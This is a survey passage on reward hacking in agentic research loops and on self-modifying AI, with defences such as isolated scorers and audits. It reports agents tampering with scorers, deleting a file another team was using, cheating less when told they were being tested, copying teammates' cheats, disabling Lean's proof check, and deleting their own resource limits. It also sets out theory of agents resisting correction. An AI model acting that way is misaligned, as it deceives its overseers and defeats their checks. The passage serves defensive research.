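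Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with a scorer and crossing other boundaries. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The ranking can help a team choose a model, but the rates don't predict what will happen in a particular training loop.

Even a low rate matters in a loop that selects for high scores. If each of 100 overnight experiments had an independent 0.8% chance of containing an exploit, the chance of at least one would be

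1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%.

The loop would probably keep that experiment, because an exploit tends to produce an unusually good score.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious shortcut. Adding the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, only dropped from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment, but it is a reason to keep access controls in place even when a model does well on a test.

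### Building the boundary

The most important step is to compute the score outside the workspace. The agent hands over a model or a list of predictions, and a separate process that the agent can't modify scores it. In autoresearch, this would mean moving the timer and the final scoring call out of *train.py*.

Opening a file submitted by the agent can run code hidden in it. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly found that Python's pickle format let agents execute code during scoring. A format that stores only numbers avoids the problem. If the scorer has to run the agent's model code, as it would in autoresearch, that code needs its own sandbox.

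The text a language model reads also contains the answers, since each word is the correct prediction for the position before it. If an edit accidentally let the model look ahead, its score would be nearly perfect even though the scorer hadn't changed. A simple test is to change the later words in a passage and check that the predictions at earlier positions stay the same.

The next step is to restrict what the agent can read. The team should store test labels where only the scorer can read them, which would have removed the opportunity to cheat in BAITBENCH's third task. If the benchmark is public, the team also needs new, private test items, because blocking the network won't remove what a model memorized in its original training.

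A log of every experiment, including the discarded ones, could also spread exploits between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected. The team can keep the full log for itself and remove rejected exploits from the copy that agents read.

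Restrictions can have gaps, so the runner should also log which files each process opens. Atinafu and Cohen's logger worked inside the main process and could miss files opened by other programs that the agent started. The operating system could log those too. The log has to cover the whole run because agents tend to do legitimate work before attempting an exploit. In the exploits that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run.

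After the agent finishes, the team should recompute the result from the submitted files, preferably on a held-out test. In the two BAITBENCH tasks that measure prediction error, the median error of submissions judged as hacking was 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one. For the other submissions, the difference was 0.012. The judges had seen these results, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it shows that a held-out test can clearly expose a shortcut.

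The agent's summary is no substitute for reading its code. The numbers in Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sometimes differed from those in the code, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct cheating verdicts for errors.

Finally, the team should check where the model came from, because a score can be accurate even if the agent downloaded the model instead of training it. The most direct check is to rerun the submitted training script from the original base model in a clean environment and see whether it produces a similar score. Ten hours on an H100 cost at most about $30 at the prices Rank and colleagues give.

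A rerun would reproduce any contamination, so the training data need a separate check. Searching only for the names of test functions can miss copied problems. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that did this in one PostTrainBench run, and it would have missed the copied problems in another run, where Opus 4.6 added a suffix to the function names. Those problems still had their original descriptions and test cases, which a broader text search could have found.

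### Making the boundary machine-checkable

A team can easily miss a gap when it checks all this by hand. BenchShield, the system built by Zheng and colleagues, turns the boundary into conditions that software can check. It divides a run into setup, the agent's work, handover, scoring, collection of the score and release of results. Seven conditions apply:

| Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
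| Protected data stay hidden from the agent | The agent can read the test labels |
| The agent can't change anything that belongs to the scorer | The agent edits the scoring script |
| Only declared files pass from the agent to the scorer | The scorer loads a leftover settings file |
| The score comes from the scorer's own output | The loop reads a score that the agent wrote |
| Failures count as failures | A crash counts as a pass |
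| Nothing protected or left over reaches later runs | An error message reveals expected answers |
| Accepted work serves the task's purpose | The agent submits copied answers |

Zheng and colleagues wrote the first six conditions in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely. A program then checked the possible states of this small model and confirmed that safe configurations never reach a forbidden state and still allow an honest solution. This validates the rules, but it doesn't show that a real server enforces them.

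For each task, BenchShield uses a file called a binding, which lists who may access each resource and what the agent may hand over. Before a run, BenchShield checks whether protected information could reach the agent, or whether the agent could influence the scorer, by any route the binding doesn't allow. During the run, it records what happens, so it can distinguish runs where the agent used a forbidden route from runs where such a route existed but the agent didn't use it. If the evidence is incomplete, it reports the run as inconclusive.

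The check before the run found 77 to 100% of the known exploit routes, depending on the benchmark, so a clean result doesn't guarantee that a task has none. When Zheng and colleagues replayed 60 exploits to test the full system, BenchShield flagged 50 as violations, called 8 inconclusive and reported the other 2 only as vulnerable tasks. It certified none as clean. It also wrongly flagged 3 of 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks. Among the runs that received a verdict, it was right 96% of the time. A language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time, which strongly supports keeping records that the agent doesn't produce.

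The rule-based part takes less than two minutes and needs no language model, so it could run on every submission. The full audit costs $5 to $10 per run.

A team that can't install such a system can still get much of the protection. Of the six isolation methods Zheng and colleagues examined, running the scorer in a separate environment helped most, removing 82 to 95% of the exposures under the first four conditions. Hiding the scorer's files until scoring began had most of the same effect for the first condition. Blocking the network removed only about 2%, because nearly all the exploits in their collection were local, but it would presumably matter more for the public benchmarks in PostTrainBench.

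### What a perfect boundary misses

None of the isolation methods helped with failures that count as successes. Such a failure could arise from BAITBENCH's instructions, which tell the agent to log a crashed experiment with a score of 0.000000. Two of the tasks measure prediction error, for which zero is perfect, so a selection rule that read only the score column would choose the crashed experiment. To avoid this, the rule has to use the log's separate status column.

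A permitted submission can also undermine a protected scorer. In one case described by Zheng and colleagues, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, and an isolated scorer rebuilt the project from scratch. The agent was supposed to submit a source file, and the one it submitted switched off Lean's central proof check and then supplied an invalid proof, which received full marks. The scorer should have set the option controlling that check itself and rejected any file that changed it.

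An evaluator can be well protected from the agent and still use a weak criterion, as with the sorting tests that accepted an empty list. In BAITBENCH, an agent can average each customer's past values without any forbidden access, and the scorer correctly computes the public error. This method fails for new customers, but only a test with customers who don't appear in the training data would show that.

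Before the search, a team can look for such weaknesses by submitting bad solutions on purpose. For the customer task, it could submit a model that ignores all 50 features and predicts each customer's past average. If that model scores well but the team wouldn't be happy to use it, the team should change the test before giving the task to an agent.

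## Requiring proof before an agent changes itself

When an agent edits only training code, a bad edit usually damages only the model it is training. But an agent that edits itself also changes how it decides on the next edit, so one bad decision can lead to worse ones. Tests on a sample of tasks can miss this problem. The strictest alternative is to accept a change only if the agent has proved mathematically that the change is an improvement.

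### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003) worked out this rule in *Gödel Machines* for a hypothetical computer that can rewrite all of its own software. He named the computer after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a program p that has two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for useful rewrites of p. The searcher reasons from axioms, which the designer supplies and which describe:

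- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the rewards for certain inputs and the costs of computing and acting;
- whatever is known about how the environment responds;
- the rules of arithmetic, probability and string handling;
- the initial contents of memory, including the code of p itself;
- the utility function u, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

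The search for a rewrite then goes as follows:

1. The searcher runs many short programs, called proof techniques, and divides its time among them according to preset probabilities.
2. Each technique can write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*, and build a proof line by line. The available instructions make it impossible to add an invalid line.
3. A checking routine looks for a proof that ends in the target theorem, which has the form

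   u(run *switchprog* at time t) > u(keep running p at time t).

4. If the proof is complete before time t, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the target theorem includes everything the machine would gain by continuing to search. Suppose rewrite A would bring a total reward of 100. If the machine kept searching, it would find a rewrite worth 130 but lose 20 in reward by waiting. Continuing is then worth 110, so the target theorem for A is false and the machine can't prove it from accurate axioms. If it lost 40 instead, continuing would be worth only 90, and the machine could accept A. Every accepted rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would find later. The left-hand side similarly includes all the changes that the rewritten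 program would later make.

The searcher doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster code.

### What the proof takes for granted

Schmidhuber's theorem holds for any formally specified utility function, including a bad one. If the designer used the sorting score that GenProg exploited, a Gödel machine could prove that it should always return an empty list. The proof would be correct, because it concerns the score E and not the true objective V. Such a mistake could also become permanent. Schmidhuber describes environments where repeating one simple action forever maximizes utility. There, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

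The axioms matter as much as the utility function. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The designer presumably wants whatever normally causes that input, but the axiom rewards the bits themselves. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that proofs about a goal in the outside world depend on assumed prior probabilities, and that even simple statistics about past observations require assuming a reliable memory.

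There are also good changes that the machine can't prove are good. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that no universal procedure can certify improvements, in line with Henry Rice's theorem that no program can decide every non-trivial question about what other programs do. Schmidhuber answers that a Gödel machine ignores any change it can't prove useful. This keeps out bad changes, but the machine may pass up many good ones and might never change at all.

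A Gödel machine can replace its own utility function, much as an agent can change its scorer if the scorer isn't locked, but it must first prove that the replacement is better according to the current function. A new function that gives huge rewards for nothing would fail this test.

### How an agent judges its future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* what happens when an agent judges the future differently. In their model, each action also sets the agent's next utility function or its next policy (its rule for choosing actions). The agent can make any modification at any time.

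Their example is a chess agent whose text interface has a bug. By submitting a certain command instead of a move, the agent can change its utility function so that it always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose the agent will play ten games, gets 1 for each win, and wins 60% of games with its present utility function. After the change, every move is equally good by its new standard, so it plays carelessly and wins 10%. It can make the change during the first game without affecting that game's result.

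| Type of agent | How it judges future games | Value of keeping the function | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present function, taking into account how it will really play | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because all ten games will then count as perfect. The realistic agent expects 0.6 wins from the first game and 0.1 from each of the other nine, so it keeps its function. The ignorant agent sees no difference and might make the change by accident.

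Everitt and colleagues prove these results in general. For a hedonistic agent, setting the utility to 1 is always optimal. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, because choosing a worse successor would be a suboptimal action. This holds even if the utility function doesn't penalize self-modification, so the agent can still accept harmless changes such as faster code.

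The result also means that if the original utility function was wrong, a realistic agent will resist people's attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learns, the agent will have a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so it doesn't rule out that the chess agent hacks the chess program to report wins, which its present utility function would count as real.

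### Causal paths to the reward

In their later analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat both routes together. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, starting from the agent's action and ending at its reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from an action to a reward, and even then the agent may have no such reason.

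The intended path is

action → state of the world → reward.

When the agent can affect its reward function, there is a second path:

action → reward function → reward.

The test case is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two squares that reverse the values of rocks and diamonds.

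| Design | What the best agent of this kind does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Makes both objects valuable and collects both |
| Judges by its present reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges by its present reward function and plans as if it would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |
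| Treats what the user wants as unknown and learns about it from the user | Visits the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user corresponds to the realistic agent of 2016. The agent that plans as if nothing would change resembles the ignorant agent, whose indifference now looks useful because it lets people correct a mistake. Which is better depends on whether the team worries more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to change it.

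Learning from the user avoids this choice but brings other problems. The designer has to specify how the user's behavior relates to what the user wants, and an error in that specification could lead the agent to ignore a valid correction. The agent also has a reason to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it could go as far as forcefully interrogating the user.

These designs leave open a path through the reward function's inputs:

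action → observations → reward.

In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's belief about where the diamonds are, an idea Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard. An agent that knows it attached a picture won't believe a diamond is there. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. If one version of the agent writes "90% likely to be state 1" as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor writes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function will reward the opposite behavior.

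Another remedy is a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, it could give a reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops. This example proves that a safe reward function exists, but anyone who knew the right moves could program them directly.

All these results depend on assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The designs also can't fix a reward function that was wrong from the start, unless the agent learns a better one from the user. Everitt and colleagues argue for these designs because they expect sufficiently capable agents to get around most forms of isolation. With today's language-model agents, however, nobody can simply set the utility function the agent uses to judge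 its future, so access controls remain the practical defense.

### The Löb obstacle

A realistic agent has to predict what its successor will do. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) explain why this is hard in a system based on proof. They study "tiling" agents, which approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the same pattern repeats.

Let T be the agent's proof system. The proposed successor also uses T and will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. To approve this successor, the agent would like to prove that all its actions will be safe. For each possible action b, it therefore needs to show:

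if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to this. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer." For instance, if T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", it would also prove 0 = 1.

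The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action its successor might take is safe. An earlier version usually can't predict the decisions of a more capable successor, so this requirement defeats the purpose of building one. The agent can instead approve a successor with weaker axioms, if its own axioms are strong enough to prove the weaker ones sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before.

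This also affects the Gödel machine. If a rewrite leaves the machine with a proof searcher, the current program may need to show that the changes the new searcher accepts will be improvements. Schmidhuber's theorem remains true because it describes only the rewrites that the machine accepts, but the machine may accept very few.

Simply letting the agent trust itself doesn't work either. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that this can lead to a procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes, and may wait if it can prove that tomorrow's version will press it or make sure a later version does. An agent that trusts tomorrow's version can prove this, so it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after, and the agent never presses the button.

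*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) examines a smaller concession, which lets a machine act on either a proof of A or a proof that A is provable. The machine might prove that at least one of "A" and "A is provable" is true without proving either of them. The rule then doesn't let it act, even though acting would seem justified.

Other proposals change how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of belief, partly by dropping the assumption that agents always know what they know, so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses estimates that later arguments can overturn. It suggests that a system making such estimates could plausibly trust itself, but this is a conjecture, and nobody has fully specified such a system.

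In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that use probabilities to maximize expected utility, to which the Löb obstacle does not apply. They study updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. They sketch proofs that such agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves, provided the environment rewards their behavior and not how they reach their decisions.

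The simpler proof covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, which leaves no later decisions to trust. For an agent that decides one step at a time, the proof needs the further assumption that its separate decisions never work against each other. Demski and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. An agent chooses a button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is red is more than two-thirds, it will press red, although pressing green both times would earn more. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent trusts its own decisions only by assuming that they are good.

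### Small errors that grow

An agent that can reason about its successors may still make small errors, but the 2016 theorem on realistic agents assumes perfect optimization. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) instead study an agent whose choices can fall short of the best possible expected utility by up to ε. The agent receives utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

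If the agent can't modify itself, its shortfall stays within ε. If it can, the expected shortfall at step t, measured from that step onward, can reach

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

This is because a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the first step. The first version may accept a change that causes the loss as long as this discounted loss is no more than ε.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, for example, an agent's expected discounted reward is at most 10. If a change made the agent useless from step 67 onward, the first version would calculate the loss as 10 × 0.9^66 ≈ 0.0096, which is within its margin of error. As time passes, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps, until it equals all the reward the agent could still expect. With γ = 0.99, reaching that point takes more than 900 steps. This loss doesn't matter if people discount the future as steeply as the agent does,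 but designers often use discounting only to make planning feasible and care just as much about the agent's later performance.

Tětek and colleagues find that the losses from other imperfections don't grow this way. If an agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, however often it modifies itself. The loss from errors in its beliefs or discount rate also has a fixed limit. Such an agent never sees a reason to make itself worse by its own slightly wrong standards.

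This limit can be too loose to be useful, because ε is the largest error anywhere. If a scoring bug gives full marks to a worthless result, ε is 1 and the limit is 20. That is twice the most the agent could lose, so the limit guarantees nothing.

These results are worst cases. The model lets the agent make any change at any time and gives people no chance to correct it, and a typical agent might do much better. But the model isolates the effect of inheritance well because, with the same utility function and the same size of error, the loss can grow only if the agent's choices determine what its later versions do.

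### Why working systems use tests

Schmidhuber had used tests himself before he designed the Gödel machine. His earlier self-modifying learners ran a success-story algorithm, which occasionally paused and undid any change that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. He considered proof more powerful, partly because testing a lifelong behavior properly would take the machine's whole life.

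According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), the modern successors of the Gödel machine still modify themselves but rely on measured or learned improvement instead of proof. One of them, the *Darwin Godel Machine*, judges edited coding agents by their benchmark scores. Better theorem provers alone wouldn't make proof practical. Proving that a new prompt improves a coding agent would require axioms describing how a language model with billions of parameters responds to that prompt and which tasks users will bring. Nobody knows how to write those axioms, whereas running the agent on a few hundred tasks is easy.

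In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to recover part of the guarantee. Their system accepts a change only if a statistical test supports it, and all the tests share one error budget. A budget of 5% could allow the first test a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement then stays below 5%, however long the system runs. If every test had its own 5% allowance, the chance of accepting at least one of 20 useless proposals would be 64%. But under the shared budget, later changes need much stronger evidence, so the system misses more real improvements.

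The certificate applies only to the objective that the tests measure, which may differ from what people want. A Gödel machine has the same limitation with its utility function, but its proofs compare whole futures, and tests do not. Suppose an edit makes a coding agent slightly better at today's tasks but damages the code it uses to edit itself. The target theorem takes into account every later change that the damage would spoil, so a Gödel machine with accurate axioms would reject the edit if that harm outweighed the gain. On a benchmark, the edited agent would score higher unless one of the tasks happened to use the damaged code. The team might notice the damage only several versions later, and would then need a stored copy of the undamaged agent to go back to.

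## Accepting an agent's changes to itself on test scores

Programs that change themselves based on a score existed before language models. Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, which used rules of thumb called heuristics to explore new concepts and could also rewrite those heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon reached nearly the maximum worth without discovering anything, by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, so they could have edited any safeguard too. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where they couldn't change it.

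The table compares five later systems built on language models, roughly in order of how much each can edit. All five keep the model's weights and the scoring tasks fixed.

| System | What it can edit | What else stays fixed | Which changes it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The code of new agents | The agent that writes them | Every agent that it evaluates |
| STOP | A program that improves other programs, including itself | The scoring function and the number of rounds | Whatever the current version returns |
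| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code, including its tools and workflow | The choice of which agent to edit next, and the prompt that asks for a proposed change | Every agent that can still edit code |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same as the Darwin Gödel Machine | The rules for choosing which agent to edit or test next | Every new agent |
| Hyperagents | The code that does the tasks and the code that decides on changes | The choice of which agent to edit next, except in one experiment | Every agent that still runs |

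None of these systems has a fixed rule that a new version must score higher than its parent. STOP leaves the decision to the program it is editing. The other four also keep weak versions, and use scores to decide which agents to build on and which one to deliver at the end.

### Designing other agents and improving the improver

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) introduced ADAS, in which one language-model agent, the meta agent, designs others. The meta agent describes a new idea, writes it as a function called *forward*, and checks twice that the design is new. The system then runs the new agent on validation data. If the code fails, the meta agent can try up to five times to repair it. According to *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), loops of this kind add every evaluated agent to an archive, and the meta agent reads a selection of them before writing the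 next one.

The agents in the ADAS archive never design new agents, however good they become, so ADAS is an ordinary program search that produces agents.

STOP gives the designing program its own code to work on. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, call this program an improver. It takes a solution s and a function u that scores solutions. The first improver simply asks GPT-4 for several better versions of s and returns the one with the highest score. Over n tasks, an improver I has its own score, the meta-utility:

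û(I) = average over the n tasks of u(I(u, s)).

An improver is itself a piece of code with a score, so STOP can use it as the solution to be improved:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁).

Nothing outside the improver compares Iₜ with Iₜ₋₁. The first version picks the best candidate it finds, but if a later version chose a bad candidate, that candidate would still replace it.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP on a puzzle in which a program must work out a hidden rule about strings of bits from examples, some of them wrongly labeled. With GPT-4, the average score on new examples rose over the first three rounds, but it fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, so the same loop can make a program better or worse depending on the model. One of the better improvers, after four rounds on the puzzle, also beat the original improver on five other tasks. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem,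 but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

The researchers first stated the limits on running time and model calls in the improver's prompt, which was part of the code that the improver could edit. Later versions of the improver deleted the limits and tried to hack the reward, so the researchers moved the limits into the scoring function, which stays fixed.

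### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same agent to solve tasks and to edit itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, reasoned that editing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. They started with a simple agent that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round goes as follows:

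1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A fixed prompt asks a language model to study the parent's code and a log of its work, then describe one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks. Agents that pass this stage get 50 more, and on SWE-bench the leaders get another 140.
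5. The new agent joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code.

SWE-bench consists of real issues from Python projects on GitHub, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing single passages. They had also begun making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

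The SWE-bench score comes from tasks that the search also used to choose between agents, so luck may have inflated it. But even if the system had tested all 80 agents on 200 tasks each, luck would have raised the highest score by only about 10 points, which is too little to explain a gain of 30. Polyglot shows the inflation directly, because the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both.

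Leakage is harder to rule out. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the step 2 prompt, which contains SWE-bench's private tests for a task and their results. An agent can't see these tests while it works on the task, and the prompt asks for an improvement that isn't specific to any issue. Still, information about the tests reaches the step that decides how to change the agent.

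Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot had a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. The changes also worked with a different language model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

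Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the starting agent made all the edits, as in ADAS, and scores rose early but soon leveled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad edit made every later improvement harder. An archive helps because an agent that scores lower than its parent can still lead to a better one. The best SWE-bench agent had two such ancestors, and a rule requiring immediate improvement would have discarded both.

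### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The first control suggests that improved agents make better edits than the original one, but this doesn't mean that the agent with the highest score makes the best edits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on finished searches by comparing each agent's score, which the search had used to choose parents, with the best result among that agent's descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

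Their alternative scores an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity of an agent is the expected performance of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody can know this in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests so far:

estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade.

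Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, but its two children pass only 5 and 4 of 20. Agent B passes 8 of 20, and its children pass 11 and 14.

| | Own score | Clade total | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 21 of 60 | 35% |
| Agent B | 40% | 33 of 60 | 55% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor A as the next parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate is an average, although the quantity it estimates is defined by the best descendant. To bring the two closer, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gives more tests to agents that do well. If B's better child took 60 more tests and passed 42 of them, B's estimate would rise to 75 of 120, or 62.5%. For an agent without descendants, the estimate is its own score.

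The system chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that is plausible given the clade's test results, then edits the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw despite a low average. Editing and testing are separate steps, so the system can stop testing a new agent that keeps failing. It creates another agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of existing agents, where N is the number of tests so far. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows for about 55 agents. The final choice depends on each agent's own results, not its clade's.

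Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that knowing clade metaproductivity exactly would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. Their proof assumes, among other things, that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent matters.

The estimate predicted later success better than an agent's own score did. Its correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after the researchers removed the branch containing that descendant from the calculation. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. With equal weights, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

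The advantage in final results was smaller. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231, partly because it can edit and test agents in parallel. A longer run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent scored 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent.

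### Hyperagents

People wrote the prompt in step 2 of the Darwin Gödel Machine for coding tasks, and the agent can't change it. This limits the system outside coding, where practice at the task may not make an agent better at editing itself. A hyperagent combines a task agent and a meta agent in one program, and the meta agent can rewrite both. The meta agent starts with only the instruction to modify any part of the code.

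On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then had them work on two other kinds of task in the same run, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score over five runs, on tasks that the search hadn't used.

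| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a meta agent that never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a prompt customized by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution made by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

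The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format. The researchers say this doesn't mean the language model couldn't judge papers. Guessing between acceptance and rejection would be right about half the time. The existing solution's score of 0.630 is a fairer comparison, and it lies within the hyperagents' confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750.

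The format problem also affects the controls. A median of zero on a yes-or-no task suggests that the typical run never fixed the format. An agent that failed the first few tasks in either domain also received zero for all remaining tasks in both, so the wrong format in paper review could hide progress on robot rewards. The controls show that a meta agent that could change itself got past the format problem more reliably, but they are weaker evidence of how much better it was at improving an agent that already worked. The customized Darwin Gödel Machine did nearly as well as the hyperagents, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

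A transfer experiment isolates the meta agent more directly. The researchers took hyperagents from the finished runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds, and measured how much the test score rose. The gain was 0.630 when they transferred the whole hyperagent, 0.620 when they transferred only the meta agent, 0.100 when they transferred only the task agent, and 0.0 when they transferred neither. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the meta agent, the code that makes changes.

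Here too, the initial score was zero because of the output format, so part of the 0.620 gain came from fixing the format. But a human-designed grader scored 0.670 on the same test, so the transferred meta agents produced graders nearly as good.

The earlier meta agents had mostly learned good working practice. They had added a record of scores across versions, a file of notes on what had worked and why, and a check for one-sided answers. In one case, the check exposed an agent that was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. A correction then raised its accuracy to 63%.

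Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim that improvement accelerates, which would require later rounds to bring larger gains than earlier ones for the same effort. In these experiments, progress leveled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and scoring never changed. The researchers also counted rounds rather than computation, although later agents could make more model calls in each round. In a longer test, hyperagents kept editing themselves for 200 rounds on math grading. Those with transferred code improved faster at first and reached 0.640, while those that started from scratch reached 0.610, which isn't a significant difference.

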